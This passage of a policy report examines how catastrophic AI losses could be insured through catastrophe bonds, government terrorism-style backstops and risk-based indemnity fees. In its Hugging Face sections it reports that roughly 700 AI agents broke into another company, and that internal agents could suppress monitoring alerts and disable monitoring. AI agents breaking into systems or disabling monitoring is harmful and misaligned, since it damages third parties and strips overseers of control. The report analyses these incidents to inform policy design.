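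The Bank points out that the world's poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported COVID-19 cases when the outbreak met the conditions for payment, so the money came early in their own epidemics. This is a fair answer to the charge that the payment was useless, although countries with few tests report few cases. The Bank adds that donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the window paid out $195.84 million. But the donors could not have known in 2017 that a pandemic would arrive before the bonds matured, so the larger payout does not show that the premiums were a good price.

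Some economists thought the Bank should not have bought insurance. Lawrence Summers, its former chief economist, compared the bonds to "me insuring my toaster", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The Bank could easily have borrowed a few hundred million dollars. This objection is weaker for AI bonds, because a developer that had just caused a $20 billion loss might not be able to borrow, but the objections to the trigger still apply fully.

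### What an AI bond could measure

A bond triggered by court awards would match a developer's liability most closely, because the awards are what the developer legally owes. But it would pay slowly, and it wouldn't cover settlements, which is how most lawsuits end. If it did cover them, the developer could settle with investors' money, so investors would probably want a say in negotiations.

A trigger based on total AI claims across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault. But somebody would have to collect the figures, and much existing cover for AI losses comes from policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. An insurer might record an AI-assisted attack as a cyber claim.

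Hours of outage are much easier to measure, and outsiders can check them. But an outage trigger would miss most of the catastrophes that worry people, because a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen while it is running normally.

An independent investigator could judge whether an AI system had caused the event. This would suit complicated cases, but the payout would rest on an opinion rather than a measurement. Madhav and colleagues warn that such triggers are hard to price, and that experts may become more or less willing to declare an emergency when money depends on it.

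Leung and colleagues consider catastrophe bonds that would protect insurers against one AI model's failure at thousands of customers. They argue that such bonds do not yet exist because there is no accepted parametric trigger. Their candidate triggers include an outage, the withdrawal of a faulty version of a model, and claims above a set threshold. Outages and withdrawals may have little to do with insured losses. A hurricane comes from outside the insured companies and has a measurable strength, whereas a faulty model update has no obvious scale of severity. Leung and colleagues expect a usable trigger only after more incidents have occurred.

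A bond can work without a parametric trigger, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation. Investors bought Beazley's cyber bond, whose payout depends on how much a cyber event costs Beazley. But Beazley is an insurer whose policies limit what it owes. An AI developer's loss would depend on unsettled liability law, which makes a trigger based on the developer's actual losses much less attractive to investors.

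### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on the break-in on 26 August (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

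Suppose OpenAI had already sponsored a $1 billion bond. The thresholds in the table are invented, and the results are as of early December 2026.

| Trigger | Would the bond have paid? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own loss passes $1 billion | No, on what is publicly known |
| A court awards damages | Not yet |
| AI losses across the industry pass $5 billion | No sign of losses on that scale |
| A model puts the loss above $1 billion | Probably not |
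| OpenAI's service is down for 72 hours | No, because an outage did not cause the harm |
| An AI agent breaks into another company | Yes, on 21 July |
| At least 100 agents take part in a break-in | Yes, on 26 August |
| An independent investigator confirms a serious break-in | Yes, on 26 August |

The three triggers that would have paid would all have been false positives. The break-in was serious, but the only public figure for its cost is Hugging Face's request for $100 million worth of computing, a tenth of the bond. A contract could reduce this problem by paying in steps. The pandemic bonds did this for Ebola. Investors would lose 30% of Class B at one level of deaths and 60% at a higher one.

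Relying on a developer's first account is risky for the trigger that counts agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the attack initially seemed to involve one or two agents, but the investigation found roughly 700. Without the investigation, the bond would not have paid under that trigger.

The investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report marks. A developer might cooperate less if $1 billion depended on the findings. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause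 investigations* that METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. A bond contract, signed before any accident, could require the developer to grant that access.

California's lawsuit might never activate a court-award trigger, even if the state wins. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and asks the court to order changes to its business and make it give up profits, so the bond contract would have to specify whether surrendered profits counted as damages. Contracts also sometimes exclude events that the sponsor could foresee, and investors might point to the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

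The parties could also disagree about how many events had occurred. After the September 11 attacks, insurers and property owners went to court over whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center were one event or two. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents". If a bond covered only events costing more than $1 billion each, it would pay nothing for 80 incidents costing $50 million each, although together they would cost $4 billion.

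### Escrow first, payment after a court ruling

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil suggest a bond with two triggers. A specified technical failure would move the bond's money into escrow, which would pay out only after a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

The first step, escrow, keeps the money available. Without it, a three-year bond could mature in the middle of a lawsuit and return the principal to investors. The pandemic bonds allowed the Bank to postpone maturity by up to 12 months, but a large liability case could easily last longer. Escrow also means that a false positive delays investors' repayment instead of causing them a loss. They might therefore accept a more sensitive technical trigger than they would if the trigger released the money immediately.

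Holding $1 billion through a four-year case would still cost about $300 million if investors want 7.4% a year for tying up their capital, the same charge used earlier for reinsurers. The contract would have to specify who pays this cost.

Victims would bear more of the basis risk than the developer. Suppose the technical trigger is met in 80% of catastrophes, and courts hold the developer liable 40% of the time whether or not the trigger is met. The money would reach victims in only 32% of catastrophes. The developer would owe nothing in 60%, and would lack cover it needed in only the 8% where it was liable but the trigger was not met.

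In the Hugging Face case, a broad technical trigger would have moved the money into escrow on 21 July, where it would still be in December. If the break-in had shut down hospitals, they would have needed help within days. The contract could release a tenth of the money as soon as an investigator confirmed the event, much as the pandemic facility's cash window could pay before its insurance window. A government could also advance money to victims and recover it from the escrow account later, but the government would bear the loss if the court found the developer not liable.

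### How a trigger changes what developers do

A trigger can change how sponsors behave, because they can influence many of the things it measures. If a bond pays a developer $1 billion after 72 hours of outage, a developer that has been offline for 70 hours has a strong reason to stay offline for two more. Leung and colleagues' idea of triggering payment when a model is withdrawn raises a similar problem, because the developer decides when to withdraw it.

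Triggers that depend on the developer's own records are worse, because the developer can gain by keeping poor ones. Suppose its logs would trigger the bond's $1 billion payment but would also raise from 40% to 70% the chance that a court holds it liable for a $20 billion loss. Keeping the logs would add $6 billion to the expected loss of a developer able to pay in full, and $1.5 billion to that of a developer with only $5 billion. Both amounts exceed the bond's $1 billion, so either developer would be better off with poor records. If the bond paid victims directly without reducing what the developer owed, the developer would lose nothing by giving up the payment.

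Madhav and colleagues note that a country might look harder for cases of a disease if finding them brought in money. This incentive works because a government does not usually owe damages for an outbreak it reports. An AI developer can have the opposite incentive, because what it discovers can become evidence against it.

A developer can also profit by reporting an incident late. If the news would raise investors' estimate of the developer's annual risk from 1% to 2%, the coupon on a new $1 billion bond priced at four times the expected loss would rise from $40 million to $80 million a year. By keeping quiet until after the sale, the developer would save $120 million over three years, unless investors found out and sued. A contract could cancel cover for concealed incidents, but this would deprive victims of any money meant for them. A better rule would let the bond pay the victims and let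 investors recover their loss from the developer.

Even an honest developer may have unreliable logs. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A trigger would be safer if it used evidence from the victims' systems, or records that an outside company collected and stored beyond the agents' reach.

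An industry-loss trigger makes any one developer's records less important, but it also weakens the reward for safety, as Reti and Weil acknowledge. Suppose each of the five developers sponsors its own $1 billion bond at a multiple of 4. A developer that halves its 1% risk saves $20 million a year. Now suppose all five share one $1 billion bond, which an accident at any of them would exhaust, and split the coupon equally. The same developer then saves only about $4 million a year. Reti and Weil think their risk index could restore some of the incentive.

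With only five developers, an industry-wide loss total would not prevent manipulation very well. One $20 billion accident could account for nearly all of the year's losses, so the total would depend mostly on the records of the developer that caused it.

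## Government backstops for terrorism and pandemics

Only the state is left to pay for losses larger than insurers or bond investors will cover. The governments of the United States and Britain began backing private insurers after terrorist attacks drove insurers or reinsurers out of the market.

Before 11 September 2001, American commercial policies generally covered terrorism without mentioning it, much as many policies now cover AI. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of that, according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Construction projects went on hold because lenders insisted on terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance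 Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026).

In 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, which represents large property owners and lenders, reported that more than $15 billion of property deals had stalled or collapsed for lack of terrorism cover. The group was lobbying for federal help, and the 2001 recession had weakened demand for offices, so the figure may overstate the damage. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act that November as a three-year measure.

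### How the American backstop pays

Under the act, insurers must offer terrorism cover in most commercial property and liability lines, on much the same terms as their other cover. Customers can usually decline it. In return, the government promises to pay part of the insurers' losses, in these steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Someone must have committed a violent or dangerous act to coerce civilians or influence the government, and it must have caused at least $5 million of losses.
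2. Insured losses from certified acts must reach $200 million in a calendar year before the government pays anything.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines that the programme covers.
4. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
5. Payments stop once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion, counting both the insurers' and the government's shares.
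6. The Treasury recovers money through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover.

The last step, recoupment, depends on a benchmark of $58.7 billion for 2026. If insurers' own payments fall short of it, the Treasury must recover enough federal money to make up the difference, and must collect 140% of that amount. It can choose whether to recover the rest of the federal money.

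The Treasury had never certified an act of terrorism as of 2025, according to Sartain's testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025). The programme had still not paid a claim by June 2026, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026).

Congress has renewed the programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034. The bill would also double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million and set a 90-day timeline for the decision, according to *House Passes 7-Year Terrorism Insurance Extension* (National Association of Realtors, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize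 Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). As of the next day, the two seven-year bills still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

### A $20 billion AI loss under the same rules

If Congress extended the programme to AI accidents, and one insurer with $5 billion of eligible premiums fully covered one of the five imaginary developers, the insurer's deductible would be $1 billion.

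| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $1 billion | – |
| Other $19 billion | $3.8 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Total | $4.8 billion | $15.2 billion |

Since $20 billion is well below the benchmark, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of the $15.2 billion it paid, or about $21.3 billion. That equals 6.5% of the $327 billion in eligible premiums that insurers earned in 2025. The surcharge would fall on every business with an eligible policy, including those unconnected to the developer, such as bakeries.

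The backstop would make cover much cheaper, because a government can borrow after a disaster and doesn't have to hold idle capital beforehand. If the five developers' accidents were independent, their insurers would need a combined $4.8 billion of capital instead of $20 billion. At an annual charge of 7.4% on capital, that would save about $1.1 billion a year. If the accidents shared one cause and each developer had a different insurer, the backstop would cut the capital needed from $100 billion to $24 billion, saving $5.6 billion a year.

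The backstop would also weaken the financial incentive for safety. With a 1% chance of the loss, the insurer's expected claims are $48 million a year. Halving the risk would lower them by $24 million, so even if the premium fell by the same amount, the saving would not cover the $50 million safety programme. For the programme to break even, the insurer would have to bear $10 billion of the loss. Lawmakers could do that by raising the deductible to $7.5 billion or cutting the federal share from 80% to about 53%.

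Basing the deductible on premiums is another weakness, because an insurer that collects little in premiums has a small deductible. If the developer's captive charged a premium of only $200 million, the expected loss, its deductible would be $40 million and the government would owe almost $16 billion.

Captives take part in the terrorism programme. In 2025 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey. The Federal Insurance Office reports that captives expected to lose $408 million, of which the government would pay 68%. Larger conventional insurers expected to lose $560 million and receive nothing from the government. An AI backstop could avoid this disparity by setting each insurer's deductible as a share of the cover it sells.

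### What the free backstop has achieved

In 2003, the programme's first full year, only 27% of policies included terrorism cover. The share rose to about 60% by 2006 and was 76% in 2025. But counting policies overstates how consistently large businesses buy cover. The share of property limits with terrorism cover fell from 51% to 41% between 2024 and 2025.

Terrorism cover is cheap. Where insurers charged for it, it averaged between 2.3% and 2.8% of the total premium from 2023 to 2025, and policies accounting for about 31% of premiums included it free. The broker Aon told the Treasury that property terrorism prices had fallen by about 80% since the programme began. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, as memories of the 2001 attacks faded and no attack on that scale followed.

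Policies that cover only terrorism cost an average of $45,044 in 2025 with the federal backstop and $54,731 without it. The Treasury could not tell how much of the difference was due to the backstop, because the two groups of policies may cover different amounts and kinds of risk.

Congress has shifted part of the risk back to insurers. It raised the programme's threshold from $100 million to $200 million between 2016 and 2020, and deductibles have grown with premiums. The Treasury saw no disruption from these changes.

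The programme has proved hard to end, though. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds that efforts to develop a long-term private replacement have had little apparent success. When earlier renewals ran late, some insurers wrote policies whose terrorism cover would end if the act expired. A temporary AI backstop might be just as hard to remove.

It is harder to tell whether the backstop has made anyone careless. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues warn in their report for AIUC that the backstop is in practice a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Insurers other than captives have earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003, while the government has charged nothing for the backstop. The $64 billion does not measure the subsidy, because insurers have large deductibles and would still pay for most moderate attacks themselves.

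Even good evidence from terrorism would be a poor guide to AI. A landlord can install barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack, and they may attack the building next door instead. A frontier developer decides how powerful a model to build, how long to test it and when to release it, so subsidizing its risks could do much more harm than subsidizing a landlord's.

### Pool Re, where insurers pay in advance

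Britain charges for its terrorism backstop before an attack happens. IRA bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market, and the government and insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer, in 1993.

An insurer that joins Pool Re has to offer terrorism cover to commercial property customers who ask for it, and passes on premiums to Pool Re. After an attack, the insurer pays claims up to its retention. Pool Re then pays from its fund, which had grown to more than £6 billion by the early 2020s, and from reinsurance it has bought. If the fund and reinsurance ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re the rest, with no upper limit, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury a fee for this guarantee, which in recent years has been about half of its premium income. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims without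 needing a Treasury loan.

Businesses that buy terrorism cover pay for the British backstop, Pool Re, in advance, while the American surcharge would fall on nearly all commercial policyholders after an attack. Paying in advance reduces take-up, since many small firms outside the largest cities go without the cover. Pool Re's record provides little evidence of how it would handle a catastrophe, because its claims over three decades amount to about a tenth of its fund.

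If the five developers paid the expected cost of the government's $15.2 billion share, each would owe $152 million a year. The fund would grow as slowly as the developers' mutual would. But after an early accident, a scheme like Pool Re could borrow from the government at once and let the developers repay over many years, instead of asking them for cash during the crisis.

Charging in advance improves safety only if the charge depends on risk. Pool Re has offered small discounts for approved security measures. A 5% discount on $152 million would save $7.6 million a year. Even combined with the $24 million saved on private insurance, this would not cover the cost of the safety programme.

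### Why the pandemic backstops failed

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which copied much of the terrorism programme. Insurers could choose to sell cover for business lost in a pandemic. Once losses passed $250 million, the government would pay 95% of each participating insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year.

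The main insurance trade groups opposed the bill. One of them, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, estimated that closures were costing businesses with up to 100 employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. All American property and casualty insurers together had about $800 billion of capital, which they also needed for fires, storms and car crashes. At those rates, small businesses' losses alone would have reached the bill's $750 billion cap in less than three months. Even a 5% share of $750 billion would have cost insurers $37.5 billion.

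The trade groups instead wanted the government to carry the entire risk, with insurers only helping to sell the cover. The insurer Chubb proposed a third plan, in which insurers would take a limited share that grew over time. Congress was already funding businesses directly, including through about $800 billion in loans that it mostly forgave. This made a scheme for the next pandemic seem much less urgent, and none of the plans became law.

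The American terrorism programme relies on most policyholders escaping an attack and being able to pay a surcharge afterwards. In a pandemic, nearly every business loses income at the same time, so few can help cover the others' losses. A government can borrow to cover them and repay the debt over decades. Insurance can add little to that beyond collecting premiums and setting in advance who gets paid.

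An AI accident at one developer could resemble a terrorist attack, with most of the economy unharmed, but a flaw shared by all five developers would be closer to a pandemic. It would cost $100 billion, exactly the terrorism programme's yearly cap. If five separate insurers covered the loss, the government would pay $76 billion and would have to recover about $49 billion through surcharges, equal to 15% of a year's eligible premiums. Many of the businesses paying the surcharges would be ones the flaw had harmed.

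### Cyberattacks and AI under the existing programme

The terrorism programme already covers some cyber losses. If terrorists used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the Treasury could certify the attack, and insurers could claim for losses under eligible policies.

The programme would not cover most other AI catastrophes. An accident is not terrorism, and neither is an attack by criminals who only want money. If an AI agent broke into hospital computer systems while trying to pass a test, that would not count either, because nobody would have intended to coerce anyone. Even when an attack is certified as terrorism, the programme does not reimburse claims under professional liability policies, which cover many errors by businesses that use AI.

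Insurers can also exclude biological attacks where state law allows, and little reinsurance is available for such attacks. Terrorism cover only has to match a policy's other terms, so an insurer that excludes all AI losses could probably exclude them from the terrorism cover too.

The American Academy of Actuaries warned the Treasury that it could take a long time to identify who was behind a large cyberattack, leaving insurers unsure whether the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act applied. Such uncertainty can last for years. After the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, citing an exclusion for acts of war, and the roughly $1.4 billion case did not settle until January 2024. CSIS concludes that an AI backstop would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them.

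The Federal Insurance Office simulated a ransomware worm spreading through a common operating system and estimated insured losses of $3.3 billion in a once-in-a-century year and $49.2 billion in a once-in-a-millennium year. It assumed no policy exclusions applied, so insurers might owe less. The office is also working with the National Science Foundation, which has given planning grants for two proposed research centres on modelling terrorism and cyber risk.

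The office invited comments on the terrorism programme, and respondents disagreed about whether to create a separate cyber backstop. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wants a federal cyber reinsurance programme because it doubts that private reinsurers can cover the largest risks. The insurer AEGIS also supports a separate backstop, arguing that the terrorism act is poorly suited to cyber losses. The association of state insurance regulators disagrees because it sees no general shortage of cyber cover comparable to the shortage of terrorism cover after 2001. Two trade groups that had opposed the pandemic bill also withhold support, and one expects private solutions to develop.

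The office reports these views without recommending a backstop. Individual insurers can also differ from their trade groups. Carrier Management (2026) quoted an industry speaker who said that cyber would become insurable only with government support, because the industry's balance sheets were too small.

### Carpenter's proposal for AI disaster scenarios

As part of the terrorism programme, the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, and two co-authors proposed a similar exercise for AI.

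In the 2026 scenario, terrorists fly a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover. The Treasury specifies the location and the damage. Each insurer checks which of its policies would pay, and divides the total among itself, its reinsurers and the government. An outside contractor combines the insurers' results, so the Treasury does not see any one company's figures.

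The estimates in the Federal Insurance Office report total about $14.6 billion, mostly from the cyberattack. The government would pay a third of this, compared with 76% of the $20 billion loss in the running example, because the losses would be spread across many insurers, each paying its own deductible. If an AI failure harmed thousands of firms, private insurers would probably likewise bear a larger share of the loss than if one insurer had covered the developer.

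Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues set out the theory behind the proposal in an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (2025). They argue that analysts cannot assign probabilities to AI catastrophes they have never thought of, and they want people to invent and refine scenarios systematically so that underwriters have something to estimate. AI policy researchers already run exercises based on imaginary disasters, but AI Frontiers notes that these rarely produce professional loss estimates.

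The Treasury could describe a scenario in which a flaw in a popular model gives thousands of hospitals the same wrong answer, and ask insurers how much of the resulting loss they would owe. To answer, each insurer would have to search its own policies for silent AI cover. The exercise would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

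The answers would show how much a given disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and an insurer needs both to set a price. The terrorism exercise has also included liability claims only once, in 2020, because insurers found them too hard to predict, but liability would make up most of a frontier developer's loss.

Carpenter et al. accept that an AI disaster might spread further than any terrorist attack, but argue that insurers already study the underlying events, such as epidemics and power cuts, and that terrorism insurance also looked hopeless in 2001 but now thrives. Terrorism insurance recovered with the government carrying the largest losses, which weakens the comparison.

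### The CSIS recommendations

In September 2026 CSIS made four recommendations, of which a federal backstop was one. It wants the government to prepare the backstop but bring it in by stages, after collecting better data. The other three are:

- A national database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously in return for some legal protection, as pilots do with near misses, while the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
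- A working group of state and federal officials on AI exclusions. It would advise on how broad they should be, map what businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Government licences for independent organisations that check AI systems against safety standards, so that insurers need not rely on what customers tell them.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, funded the report. Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations checking them, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state could withdraw a checker's licence, and that an insurer relying on its work would still have money at stake.

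CSIS prefers a backstop modeled on nuclear liability rather than terrorism insurance, with federal money paying only after the industry's own runs out. Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million of private cover for each developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion and one developer had a $20 billion accident, private cover would pay $500 million, the pool would pay $19.5 billion and the government would pay nothing. If all five developers had accidents of that size at once, their private cover would pay $2.5 billion, the pool $20 billion and the government the remaining $77.5 billion.

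This would protect taxpayers from a single accident but would reward safety no better than the terrorism model. If the five developers shared the pool's payments equally, halving one developer's risk would save it about $22 million a year, compared with $24 million under the terrorism model. But the other four would save $78 million, so they would have good reason to insist on the safety programme.

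The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. CSIS replies that if they are right, nobody will use the backstop and it will cost nothing. But a free promise to pay $15.2 billion, with a 1% chance each year of having to do so, has an expected cost of $152 million a year, even if decades pass without a claim. The promise could also change how much risk developers take, long before anyone makes a claim.

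### Whether the state should charge for a rescue

One argument for a priced backstop is that the state would probably pay anyway. Congress set up a compensation fund for victims within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, and Japan's government advanced most of the compensation after Fukushima. If a developer with $5 billion had a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and the government covered the other $15 billion, the government's expected cost would be $150 million a year. It currently charges nothing for taking that risk. A scheme agreed in advance could charge for it and require safety measures, and victims would already know how to claim.

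Opponents of backstops can reply that rescuing victims is different from protecting the developer. In an improvised rescue, the government could let the developer go bankrupt before compensating victims. Under a backstop like the terrorism programme, the developer's insurance would pay the claims and its shareholders would keep their company.

The table shows what a developer would save each year by halving its risk. Where there is a backstop, the developer buys full cover, and its private premium rises and falls with its risk.

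| Arrangement | Developer with $20 billion | Developer with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and the state pays victims only after bankruptcy | $100 million | $25 million |
| Free backstop | $24 million | $24 million |
| Backstop with a flat fee | $24 million | $24 million |
| Backstop with a fee that follows risk | $100 million | $100 million |
| Free backstop, but the state later recovers what it can from the developer | $100 million | $49 million |

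The objection that a backstop subsidises risk-taking is therefore strongest for the richest developers. A free backstop would remove three-quarters of their financial incentive to be safe. It would barely change the incentive of a developer with $5 billion, which already expects others to pay for most of the harm. A flat fee would repay taxpayers but give neither kind of developer more reason to be careful than a free backstop would.

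A fee based on risk would restore the developer's full financial reward for running the safety programme. The fee would not need to be very accurate, because the programme would pay for itself even if the fee fell by just over a third of the amount that the lower risk justified. Recovering the money from the developer afterwards would remove the need to estimate the risk in advance, and would give a company able to repay $15.2 billion enough financial reason to run the programme. For a developer able to repay only $5 billion, the programme would still cost $1 million a year more than it saved.

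## Losses no fund could pay: state indemnity fees and damages for near misses

A government can borrow far more than any insurer or developer, but some AI catastrophes would cost more than even a government could pay. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, according to an interview by Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. At that value, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, or about two years of US federal revenue. A worse disaster might leave no working courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to file a claim or receive a payment.

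Gabriel Weil, a law professor, calls losses that no fund could pay practically non-compensable. He argues in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that they make up most of the expected harm from AI. Even a very unlikely disaster can account for most of the expected harm if it is large enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, five times the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $20 billion.

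Suppose one of the five imaginary developers trains a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer with $5 billion expects to pay only $500,000 of it. To make the developer take the other $99.5 million into account, somebody has to charge it before the catastrophe happens. Trout would charge a fee for training the model. Weil would instead increase the damages a developer pays when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

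### Trout's indemnity fee

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, last revised in July 2025, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that would work like this:

1. The law makes developers alone liable for catastrophes their models cause, and the government promises to pay the claims.
2. Every developer that trains a model above a set level of effective compute has to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.
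3. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
4. Each year or so, the government asks experts how likely each disaster is. Most of the experts are independent, but developers have to answer too if they want to train new frontier models.
5. The agency multiplies each probability by the harm and charges the developer the total for each training run.

In the example, the fee would be $100 million. A developer would owe the full amount even if it had too few assets to pay for a catastrophe, and it could not train the model if it could not afford the fee. Trout accepts that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either. For those disasters, the indemnity is worthless and the fee is only a tax on risk.

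How well the fee rewards safety depends on the survey's questions. A fee based only on compute would have much the same flaw as the old federal fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on power output. Suppose all five developers train models of the same size and one spends $50 million to halve its model's risk. If the questions cover each developer separately, the safer developer's fee falls by $50 million. If they cover only models of that size, the average risk falls by a tenth and the safer developer saves $10 million. Trout's sample question mentions only compute, though the paper also refers to individualised fees.

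Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research through quadratic financing. Developers choose projects to support, and the government tops up their contributions. To set a project's total funding, the government adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which $20 million is public money, whereas if one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The method therefore favours research that many developers find useful. A developer could cheat by splitting its $5 million among five front companies, so the scheme would need checks against this.

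### The Bayesian Truth Serum

A government can usually reward forecasters for being right, but Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that this fails for global catastrophes because nobody expects to enjoy a reward afterwards. An expert who can collect only if the catastrophe doesn't happen does best by reporting a risk of zero.

Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts how many others will choose each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

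log(share of people who gave the answer ÷ average share predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 experts judge whether a model's chance of causing a $1 trillion loss is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Thirty choose the higher figure, and each of them predicts that 30% of the group will do so. The other 70 choose the lower figure, and each predicts that 17% will choose the higher one.

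| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 20% | +0.40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 79% | −0.12 |

The 30 worried experts earn more, although they are in the minority. (The full method also pays for accurate predictions.)

Experts do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried expert expects 30% of the group to agree but knows that calmer colleagues will have predicted fewer, and so expects the higher figure to be more common than the group predicted. A calm expert reasons the same way about the lower figure but, in this example, overestimates how many people will agree. The argument works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest.

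In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, without knowing that 24 were invented. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Participants who could win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than the control group, even when they also earned the 10 cents.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using any of them in policy yet. In most tests of the truth serum, researchers simply told people that honesty would earn them the most money, so the results showed that people believed the claim, not that the formula worked. AI developers could hire economists to check whether it does. Knowing whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 is also very different from knowing whether you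 recognise a name.

It might be simpler and more effective to pay forecasters more for being close to the group's combined estimate. Lehmann cites a 2025 study in which this method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring them against actual outcomes. But it may give an expert who knows something the others don't little reason to reveal it.

### Who would set the fee

The truth serum rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's theorem, which include a large group, a shared starting belief and conditional independence (roughly, that people's errors are unrelated). Experts on AI risk read the same papers and talk to one another. If an influential paper is wrong, most of them may repeat its mistake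 and be paid for it.

Publicity can also weaken the panel's incentive to be honest. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec recognised that the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero when people already know how common each answer is. Trout would forbid participants to survey experts themselves shortly before taking part. But researchers regularly publish surveys about AI risk, and after the first year participants could infer roughly what the panel had said from the fee.

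Developers would also have a financial reason to understate the risk. If the agency used the simple average of the 100 answers above, one developer that switched from the higher figure to the lower would cut its own fee by about $10 million. Trout suggests either paying much more for honesty or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, so it would have no reason to understate the risk but would have a reason to exaggerate it.

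The five developers could still collude. If they all gave the lower figure, each would save about $40 million, even though its own answer is left out of the calculation. Trout would fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers, but the developers might be able to collude without an explicit agreement. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, people who repeatedly played a game using a related method soon settled on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

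Independent experts can have interests too. Many of the people best qualified to answer do safety research, which the fees would help pay for.

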